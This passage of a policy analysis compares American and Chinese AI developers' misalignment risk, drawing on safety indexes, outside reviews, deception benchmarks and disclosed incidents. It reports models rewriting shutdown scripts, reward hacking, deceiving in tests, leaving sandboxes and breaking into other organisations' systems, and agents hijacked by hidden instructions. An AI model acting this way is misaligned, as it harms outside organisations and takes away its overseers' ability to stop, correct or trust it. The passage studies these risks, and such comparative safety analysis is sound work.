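An L1 model must still pass an ordinary safety assessment, and when DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records both how much the model adds on its own and how much it adds to risks from all sources together. These steps might catch a poorly aligned model with unremarkable capabilities. A fixed limit on the tendency to deceive or resist shutdown would be more reliable because it would not change as other companies' models improved.

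The closest American counterpart to DeepSeek's system is Meta's 2025 framework, under which a danger stopped counting once another company's model could create it too. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards in response to other companies' missing safeguards rather than their abilities, but OpenAI has to announce the change, whereas DeepSeek's levels fall automatically. Other companies' progress can only lower a model's level in DeepSeek's system, but competitors can also push Anthropic to become more careful, since it has promised to try to match any better precaution that it can afford.

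DeepSeek's policy covers release, and Anthropic's promises to delay also cover development, but each company's progress can loosen the other's commitments. DeepSeek measures its models against the frontier, so a DeepSeek model at L3 may drop to L2 when Anthropic builds a stronger model. When DeepSeek closes the gap, Anthropic loses the secure lead that would oblige it to delay. DeepSeek could also strengthen Anthropic's commitment. If DeepSeek and the other competitors produced convincing evidence that their most capable models were under control, Anthropic would have to match their precautions or delay, even without a lead.

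## How much developers test, disclose and research

Testing models thoroughly, publishing the results and paying researchers to fix the problems they find all cost a company more than signing a commitment, so they are better evidence about pH and pR. Outsiders see much more of this work at American companies than at Chinese ones. American companies may do more of it, or Chinese companies may do it without disclosing it, and much of the evidence fits both explanations.

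### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest comparison. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades on the American university scale, where an A is 4 points, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

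| Company | Country | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No |

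The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. (Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.) The difference of 1.04 is about half the 2.01 difference between Anthropic and xAI, so the effect of an American victory on safety could vary greatly depending on which company wins.

The national average may be the wrong figure to use, since pH depends on which American company wins. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind wins, the relevant American average is 2.32, and the gap widens to 1.58. If xAI wins, the American score is slightly below the Chinese average.

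The domain grades show where the difference between the countries comes from. Converting the letters back into numbers gives these approximate averages:

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
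| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap is widest in risk assessment, where reviewers looked for evidence that a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders check the results. It nearly disappears in current harms, which deals most directly with outcomes such as safety benchmark scores and serious incidents. So the Index is good evidence that Chinese companies document less, but weaker evidence that their models are more dangerous. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

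The current-harms grades take into account lawsuits over suicides, sexualised images of children and military contracts, which are weak evidence of whether a model would resist its developers. An F for xAI and a D− for Meta lower the American average.

Existential safety, the domain closest to misalignment, covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, and alignment research. All three Chinese companies got an F, but so did Meta and xAI, and the best grade was a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". If an inadequate plan would fail about as often as having no plan, the difference between a D+ and an F would hardly affect the risk.

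### How fair the Index is to Chinese companies

Four of the five American companies answered the institute's survey, but only one of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, did. The survey asked about things that companies seldom publish, such as their whistleblowing rules and how they test models before using them internally, so companies that didn't answer missed a chance to raise their scores. But Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which didn't answer, so failing to reply probably explains little of the gap between the American and Chinese companies' scores.

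One indicator in the Index is whether a company has endorsed a statement that the institute organised in October 2025 as part of its own campaigning. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. This indicator could lower the grades of every company that wants to build superintelligence, whatever its country, so it does not obviously favour American companies. A bigger problem for readers is that the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader moved a score.

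Several indicators fit American and European companies better than Chinese ones. Companies get credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy, signing the European Union's code of practice and reporting to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to. A Chinese company may instead deal with its regulator in private. To correct for this, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese law in each domain. This may well have helped the Chinese companies, because the institute writes that their ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than their own choices.

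The reviewers were unimpressed by companies that leave the most extreme risks to the government, an approach the institute's recommendations call "complete passivity". Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the government checks. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and on what AI systems say. A company that did only what those authorities required might do little about misalignment.

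Some of the evidence is already out of date. DeepSeek got an F for safety frameworks because it had none, but it published its risk policy in December. If the policy had earned the C− that Meta received, DeepSeek's overall score would have risen from about 0.47 to 0.75, and the Chinese average from 0.74 to 0.83. Reviewers also graded the American companies before the summer's hacking incidents and training pauses, which could have raised or lowered their scores.

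### Published results and private tests

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the firm found a published safety result it could match to the specific model for 31 of them. Only nine of the 31 had a result by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result specific to the model.

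The 3.6% figure depends heavily on the total of 857 models. That is an average of 95 models per company in less than six years, so the count must include far more than flagship models. Nobody expects a full safety report for every small or specialised model. If only 100 of the 857 were flagships, and all 31 published results concerned them, the rate for flagships would be 31%, which is still poor but would lead a reader to a different conclusion. The count also combines models from 2021, when hardly anyone tested for loss of control, with models from this year. A separate rate for 2026 would be more useful.

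There is no comparable American figure, because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies' releases. Anthropic and OpenAI routinely publish test results with a new flagship and would surely do better. But Google, Meta and Microsoft have also released many small models over the same years, and counting all of those might make the American percentage low too. It is harder to excuse that only nine models had results by launch, because results published later can't help outsiders object before people download the weights.

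The count also leaves out private tests, and there is some evidence that Chinese companies run them. The *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown. Chang and Hsiao attribute DeepSeek's silence partly to Beijing's caution, which encourages companies to keep information about AI risks confidential.

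The Chinese state also tests models. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but it has anonymised most of the results it reports. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that CAICT expanded its benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception and loss of control. The benchmark had previously focused mainly on content, resistance to attack and safety in particular applications.

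A private test can lower pR as much as a published one if the company acts on the results, but outsiders who haven't seen them cannot press it to act. Anonymised results have a similar drawback, because a bad result doesn't threaten a company's reputation if readers can't tell which company it belongs to.

Chinese companies have begun to disclose more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, describes MiniMax's disclosures about its new flagship model, M4. MiniMax said that M4 could combine software flaws to escape a sandbox and attack the company's own infrastructure, and that it had strengthened its defences as a result. It also left some capabilities out of the public version and offered them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. A company concerned only about its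 image would probably not have disclosed that its model could do this, although the disclosure also advertises the model's abilities.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The Index's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, so publishing the results does not establish their quality. The reviewers also worried that outside testers are less independent when the developer pays them, citing Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI told the institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", too late to prevent any harm during that period.

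Two evaluators published unusually detailed outside reviews in the autumn of 2026. METR examined Anthropic's case that its models were safe, and Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. It covers three ways AI might cause a catastrophe: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment on a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If a model did have this kind of misalignment, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent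 a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on the first two claims.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

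METR's review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and METR did no testing of its own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. METR has traditionally declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. It still depends on their goodwill, because a company that dislikes a review can refuse to cooperate with the next one.

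In November METR published a second review, this time of the risk from automated research. It had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if the developer notices when a model crosses it, and METR thought Anthropic might not have noticed. The public learned of this almost four months after 15 July.

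After the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case, which the scan had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. It dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious.

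All four incidents happened during safety tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and they were online. The models were also running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when a developer measures what a model can do. More testing is therefore not automatically safer, because a company that tests dangerous capabilities carelessly can cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent.

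### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek

Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek paid for the other review. The evaluator, Concordia AI, states in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that its fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms gave Concordia more control over its text than METR had in October. Concordia still had some incentive to be lenient, because it also sells advice on AI safety and may want more work from Chinese developers.

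Concordia tested the model in five areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It used the model through an API, so it could send prompts and read answers but could not examine the model's internals or how DeepSeek had trained it. It ran the tests with and without additional guardrails, and compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI.

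It found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. The model had little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But it sometimes resisted being switched off, rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Determined attempts to get around its safety training lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

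Concordia warns against reading too much into the shutdown result, because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The model also sometimes looked up answers or exploited flaws in the testing environment instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking when a model learns it in training because it earns a high score.

| | METR, October | METR, November | Concordia AI, November |
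|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's case that misalignment risk is low | Anthropic's case that risk from automated research is low | The behaviour and abilities of one DeepSeek model |
| Access | Internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other private data | Prompts and answers only |
| Developer's power over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information | None |
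| Conclusion | Risk low, but the evidence is weak | Risk low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed | Capabilities below the frontier, but safeguards are easy to weaken |

The reviews can't be used to rank the two companies, because METR assessed the argument in Anthropic's report, while Concordia assessed a DeepSeek model. Concordia could not have discovered whether DeepSeek monitors its models internally, or whether an unreleased model has ever misbehaved. METR's October reviewers would not have noticed a tendency that was missing from Anthropic's report. To compare the companies properly, one evaluator would need to do both kinds of assessment at both companies. DeepSeek would first have to write something like Anthropic's report for the evaluator to review.

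Both evaluators found that the present danger is limited largely because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That is little evidence about pH or pR, which concern a future system powerful enough to be decisive. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

### Papers and people

Chinese researchers are publishing much more on AI safety than they used to. A LessWrong commenter cited a May 2024 count of nearly 15 papers a month. Concordia AI counted about 36 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Single months can be unrepresentative, but growth on this scale weakens OscarD's argument that few people in China work on the problem. Judging whether China has caught up with the United States would require an American count made in the same way.

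Even an exact count of papers would be an uncertain guide to the difference between pH and pR. Engineers at DeepSeek and Anthropic can read each other's published alignment research, and a published technique lowers the risk at any company that applies it, wherever it was developed. It matters more whether a particular company has enough skilled people and computing power to apply the research to its own models.

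One estimate is that each leading Chinese company has only five to ten people working on alignment. This figure is rough and depends heavily on whether it includes people who only train models to refuse harmful requests. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have several groups working on alignment and on understanding what happens inside models, so they must have considerably more people, even without counting those who only do refusal training.

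ByteDance, which owns TikTok, appears to be expanding its AI safety work. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a new top-level department, alongside the company's main AI research team, run by former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. But the department grew out of a data team, and the work TechNode lists is finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for ByteDance's models. Good data can affect how a model behaves, but the list doesn't make clear whether the department will employ many people to look for deception or resistance to shutdown.

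Other Chinese companies do some relevant work. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with safety research built into its products, and Alibaba with separate safety teams for its Qwen models and for security. DeepSeek has been trying to reduce reward hacking by its agents, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October. This work matters more for misalignment than most work on refusals, because an agent that cheats to get a high score is already pursuing something its developers did not intend. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to do it, since customers do not want a programming assistant that pretends to finish the job.

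Some American companies also commit few staff or little computing power to safety. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. OpenAI had far more chips than any Chinese developer when it promised, in July 2023, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. It set up a team for the work but disbanded it less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share.

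### Whether chip limits starve safety testing

At the Shanghai conference, several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions undermine safety by leaving Chinese laboratories with less to spend on testing. If they are right, the restrictions, which Anthropic favours as a way to keep an American lead, would make a Chinese victory less likely but would also raise pR.

Some of the safety practices that Chinese companies lack do not require chips, such as writing a safety framework, protecting whistleblowers and publishing existing results. These take staff time and a willingness to be criticised. DeepSeek wrote its policy while the chip restrictions were in force.

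Basic testing does not need many chips either. By Scott Alexander's first estimate, it would add at most about 0.1% to the cost of training a leading American model. The same tests would cost a Chinese company the same amount, so if it spent a tenth as much on training, they would add at most about 1%, which is noticeable but affordable.

The largest Chinese developers also have more money and chips than the argument implies. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October. A thousandth of that is $12 million, more than twice what Alexander thought METR spends in a year. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is roughly 750,000 chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and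 other equipment. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) includes a report that big Chinese technology firms are increasingly buying Nvidia's restricted B300 chips directly instead of through intermediaries. Smaller developers may find restricted chips much harder to get.

Companies with unrestricted access to chips can also neglect safety. Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips freely and came last in the Index, although it has much less money than its American competitors. xAI has some of the largest AI data centres in the world, so a lack of resources does not explain why it scored below two Chinese companies. The Chinese record has another possible explanation, which more chips would not change. According to the Asia Society itself, laboratories there generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules rather than as a research priority of their own.

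The argument is stronger for safety work that needs a lot of computing power. To study how misalignment arises, researchers may have to train many versions of a model, and monitoring can also use a lot of computing power, as Anthropic's review of 9.2 million transcripts did. The Asia Society adds that Chinese companies spend scarce engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. A company with only a handful of alignment researchers might well take some of them off safety work to help. When chips are scarce, using one for safety also means giving up more capability, which matters most to a company that is trying to catch up.

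However, fewer chips also mean weaker models, which need less testing for loss of control. Chip limits could leave a Chinese developer less prepared for a dangerous system but also delay when it builds one. Whether they raise pR then depends on how the company uses the extra time. If it studies loss of control or learns from others' work, the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from the missing tests. If it only tries to catch up, it will eventually reach the same capabilities with less practice at controlling them.

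ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, which will allow a partial test of whether a chip shortage was limiting their safety work. If it was, they should soon be testing and publishing more than Chinese companies that are still waiting for the chips.

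## How Chinese and American models behave in tests

Chinese developers publish less about safety than American ones and probably employ fewer people to work on alignment. If that matters, it should show in how their models behave. Outsiders can check, because Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their best models.

Most comparisons measure resistance to misuse, meaning whether a model refuses to help a criminal or terrorist. Propensity evaluations are more directly relevant to misaligned AI because they measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to its user or gets around a restriction. Chinese models mostly resist misuse less well than leading American ones. Tests of deception show no such pattern, and models from a single American company can differ more than models from different countries.

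### Resistance to misuse

The most detailed comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In July 2026, it and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tasks. In one, ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of software used in the Chrome browser and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The models most capable of cyberattacks did so 20 times on average.

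The other task simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

These scores measure hacking ability, which matters for loss of control because a model that cannot hack is less likely to escape. The evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. They had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the results don't show how often those models would normally have refused. Moonshot has since begun to limit Kimi's help with cyberattacks.

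CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published earlier in July, does compare safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that had no overtly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

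GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the American closed models.

The often-quoted hijacking result is much older. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. DeepSeek has since replaced those models. GLM-5.2's results show that the figure of 12 does not apply to Chinese models in general, but because GLM-5.2 comes from another company, they cannot show whether DeepSeek has improved.

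CAISI has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. When it published the 2025 evaluation, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick describing the evaluation as a study of "American vs. adversary AI". Still, CAISI reported GLM-5.2's good results as well as its bad ones, and a British institute shared the work on Kimi K3.

The set-up of the tests makes a bigger difference. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its online service, but tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that ordinary users face. This is a fair way to compare the danger of misuse, because a criminal can also download GLM-5.2 and even retrain it not to refuse, but it doesn't show well how the developers' training compares, since the American results combine training with filtering. Concordia AI's commissioned test of DeepSeek V4 Pro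 found that the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them. Such filters also do little about misalignment, because they check requests and answers for dangerous subjects, which an AI pursuing its own aims may never mention.

The models also differ in age and ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a similar gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April. A developer with a weaker model has less reason to build strong safeguards, and may build them as its models improve. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers some support for this, reporting that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cybersecurity risk.

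### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

CAISI mostly tests one Chinese model at a time. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform follows models from 15 developers in China and the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, Concordia uses benchmarks to give a model a capability score and a safety score, then combines the two into a Risk Index. A model's index can therefore rise because its capability score has risen, even if its safety score hasn't changed.

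Concordia uses MASK, the honesty test in xAI's framework, as one of its benchmarks for loss of control. It treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. In Concordia's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50.

*10 key insights*, a summary of that report, describes how each family of models changed over the previous year. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had a low Risk Index in every area. The Risk Index of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the three misuse areas. The summary singles out xAI's Grok, an American family, for a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. These results are more than a year old, but they broadly match the Future of Life Institute's grades.

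Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. If one can improve without the other, a model's refusals of harmful requests are a poor guide to whether its developer is solving misalignment.

In an update on 12 August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase could be due to more capable models, and some to new tests or a new way of scoring, because Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July.

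### Deception in the same test

Several groups of researchers have put American and Chinese models through identical tests of deception in 2026. Their methods differ:

- *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game with several players. Eight models each played the informed player 49 times, and the researchers classified each game as deceptive, honest or mixed.
- *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gives seven models software engineering tasks, at first with no added reward or pressure to deceive. It measures active and passive deception, terms that usually separate false statements from misleading omissions.
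- *AgentDecept* (2026) puts agents under pressure in tasks of up to 60 turns and judges whether they deceive, for instance by claiming to have finished work they have not done.

| Test | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| *Four Bridges*, deceptive games | GPT-5.6 Terra 6%, GPT-5.6 Luna 49%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90%, Claude Fable 5 100% | GLM-5.2 78% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, active deception | GPT-5.5 2.5%, Claude Opus 4.8 3.3%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 90.8% | Kimi K2.6 80% |
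| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive deception | Claude Opus 4.8 0%, GPT-5.5 44.2% | Kimi K2.6 99.2% |
| *AgentDecept*, deceptive runs | Claude Opus 5 none, GPT-6 Astra few, Gemini 3.1 Pro the most | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash few |

In the game, three OpenAI models of the same generation had deception rates ranging from 6% to 90%. Someone who compared GLM-5.2 only with GPT-5.6 Terra would conclude that the Chinese model was 13 times as deceptive. It would look slightly more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol, although that difference could be chance. Any national average would depend mostly on which models the researchers included.

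Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate of passive deception of the seven models on the software tasks, which are closer than a game to the work people give agents. But Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate of active deception, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the more honest agents in *AgentDecept*. The clearest difference on these realistic tasks is between Anthropic's Claude Opus models, which hardly ever deceived, and most of the others, whatever their country.

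Even Anthropic's advantage does not hold in every setting, since Claude Fable 5 deceived in all its games. But a game may reward deception, as poker does, so a high rate could partly reflect good play. Tasks in which the user plainly wants the truth are better evidence of what a model would do to its own developers.

A model's deception rate, and its ranking against other models, can also change when it has something to gain. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models under neutral conditions and then with inducements to deceive. In long tasks, xAI's Grok 4.5 deceived much less than Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 under neutral conditions, but more than either once it had an inducement. GPT-5.6 Sol was far more deceptive than GPT-5.6 Terra in *Four Bridges*, but far less deceptive in *DecepEval* when both had an inducement.

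Researchers often use another AI model to judge whether an answer was honest, and the choice of judge also affects the results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models bargain with each other and scored their honesty twice, first with the American GPT-5.2 as judge and then with the Chinese GLM-5.2. When the seller or buyer had private information, 10–25% of GLM-5.2's ratings of two Claude models and GPT-5.2 were for outright lies, compared with 4–7% of GPT-5.2's ratings. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4.7 as the least honest, but they disagreed about smaller differences. A gap of a few points between an American and a Chinese model could easily come from the choice of judge.

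### Whether censorship teaches models to lie

Some people worry that training a chatbot to obey China's censorship rules also teaches it to deceive. A model learns facts about the Tiananmen Square protests from its training data, and its developer then rewards it for leaving them out of its answers. If it picks up a general habit of concealing what it knows, it might later conceal things from the developer. Chinese developers would then have a source of misalignment that American ones mostly lack, which would raise pR.

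There is some evidence for the first step. Researchers who audited a DeepSeek model found that it often included politically sensitive material in its internal reasoning but omitted or reworded it in its final answer. A model trained this way has practised giving answers that don't fully reflect its reasoning, at least on certain subjects.

The evidence that the habit spreads to other subjects is weak. If the habit did spread, Chinese models should deceive more than similar American ones in tasks that have nothing to do with politics. Kimi K2.6's results fit that prediction, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's don't, although the developers of both models face the same censorship rules.

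Comparisons of open-weight models are just as inconsistent. Sceptics of the hypothesis have cited one in which GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, the lowest of any model tested, against 46.8% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 58.7% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), by contrast, an automated monitor flagged DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, for deception in 52–64% of responses, and a model labelled OSS, apparently from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, in only 8–15%. In the same paper, whether GLM deceived more often than OSS depended on what the researchers asked. GLM deceived in about 55% of cases in one comparison, far more than OSS, and in 93% in another, slightly less than OSS.

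Training a model to censor might also make it better at deceiving without making it deceive more often, and the harm would appear only once it had a reason to deceive. In the hidden-role game LieCraft, the American models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived more effectively than every Chinese model tested. Those models are now old, and the American ones may have deceived better because they were more capable in general.

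None of this rules out a small effect. Chinese and American models differ in size, training data and much else, and those differences could hide an effect of censorship or look like one. The type of censorship may matter too. A chatbot that openly declines to discuss Tiananmen is doing much the same as an American chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, and neither is deceiving anyone about the refusal. The worry makes more sense when a developer rewards a model for stating falsehoods as fact.

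A false statement is a lie only if the model has the correct information. A model that has learned the official account of an event may just be repeating it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 American and Chinese models in simulated dealings with a customer, and separates lies from mistakes by checking what the model knows. It also counts a false claim only if a supporting quotation matches the transcript. Researchers could use similar checks for political questions.

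A controlled experiment would be more informative than further national comparisons. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model to give false answers to a set of political questions and another copy to refuse the same questions openly. If the first copy then lied more about its programming work than the second, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. Until someone finds such an effect, censorship gives little reason to put pR above pH.

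### Sandbox tests and escaped agents

American developers also test how their own models tend to behave, and the results can look alarming. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

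The drop from 39% to 3.1% suggests that a developer can change this behaviour substantially within months, at least in tests. So a comparison made in the summer could have given a very different impression of Anthropic from one made in November. MiniMax's disclosure about M4 is not comparable with these figures because it concerned what the model could do, whereas Anthropic measured how often a model crossed a boundary when it had the chance.

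American agents have also crossed boundaries outside the laboratory. Agents left ExploitGym, OpenAI's environment for testing hacking skills, and attacked Hugging Face in July. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged the incident the most important news of a week in which Washington and Beijing were arguing about whose models other countries should use.

The best-known cases of this kind are American, but that does not mean American agents are more likely to misbehave, because the public learns of an incident only if someone notices and discloses it. Anthropic found its models' four intrusions by reviewing its own records, and a company that never looked would have nothing to report.

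The distortion could be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and Chinese models behave equally badly and developers in each country have ten incidents. If the American developers notice 60% of theirs and disclose 80% of those, about five become public. If the Chinese developers notice 30% and disclose 10% of those, the expected number is 0.3, so most likely none becomes public.

Hearing of no incidents is therefore much weaker evidence that a developer has had none if the developer is Chinese. On the same numbers, any one incident has a 48% chance of becoming public in the United States and a 3% chance in China. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer has had one incident or none, and then hears of none, should lower the chance of an incident from 50% to 34% for an American developer, but only to 49% for a Chinese one.

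American companies probably also have more incidents to notice. Their models are better at hacking, and their agents may do more work with access to other computers. A Chinese model might be as inclined to leave its sandbox but fail because it lacks the skill. That makes the model less dangerous today, but it is no reason to expect a later, more capable one to be safe.

This bias is weaker for attacks on other organisations, because the victim may notice and publish what it finds, whatever the developer's policy. A Chinese company could not easily keep a major attack on a foreign firm secret if investigators traced it to the company's servers. It could much more easily hide an incident that stayed inside the company or did no obvious damage. The disclosed incidents are still good evidence that pH is not negligible, because they show that American developers have failed to contain their own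 agents, but they can't show whether pH is higher or lower than pR.

### Models that suspect a test

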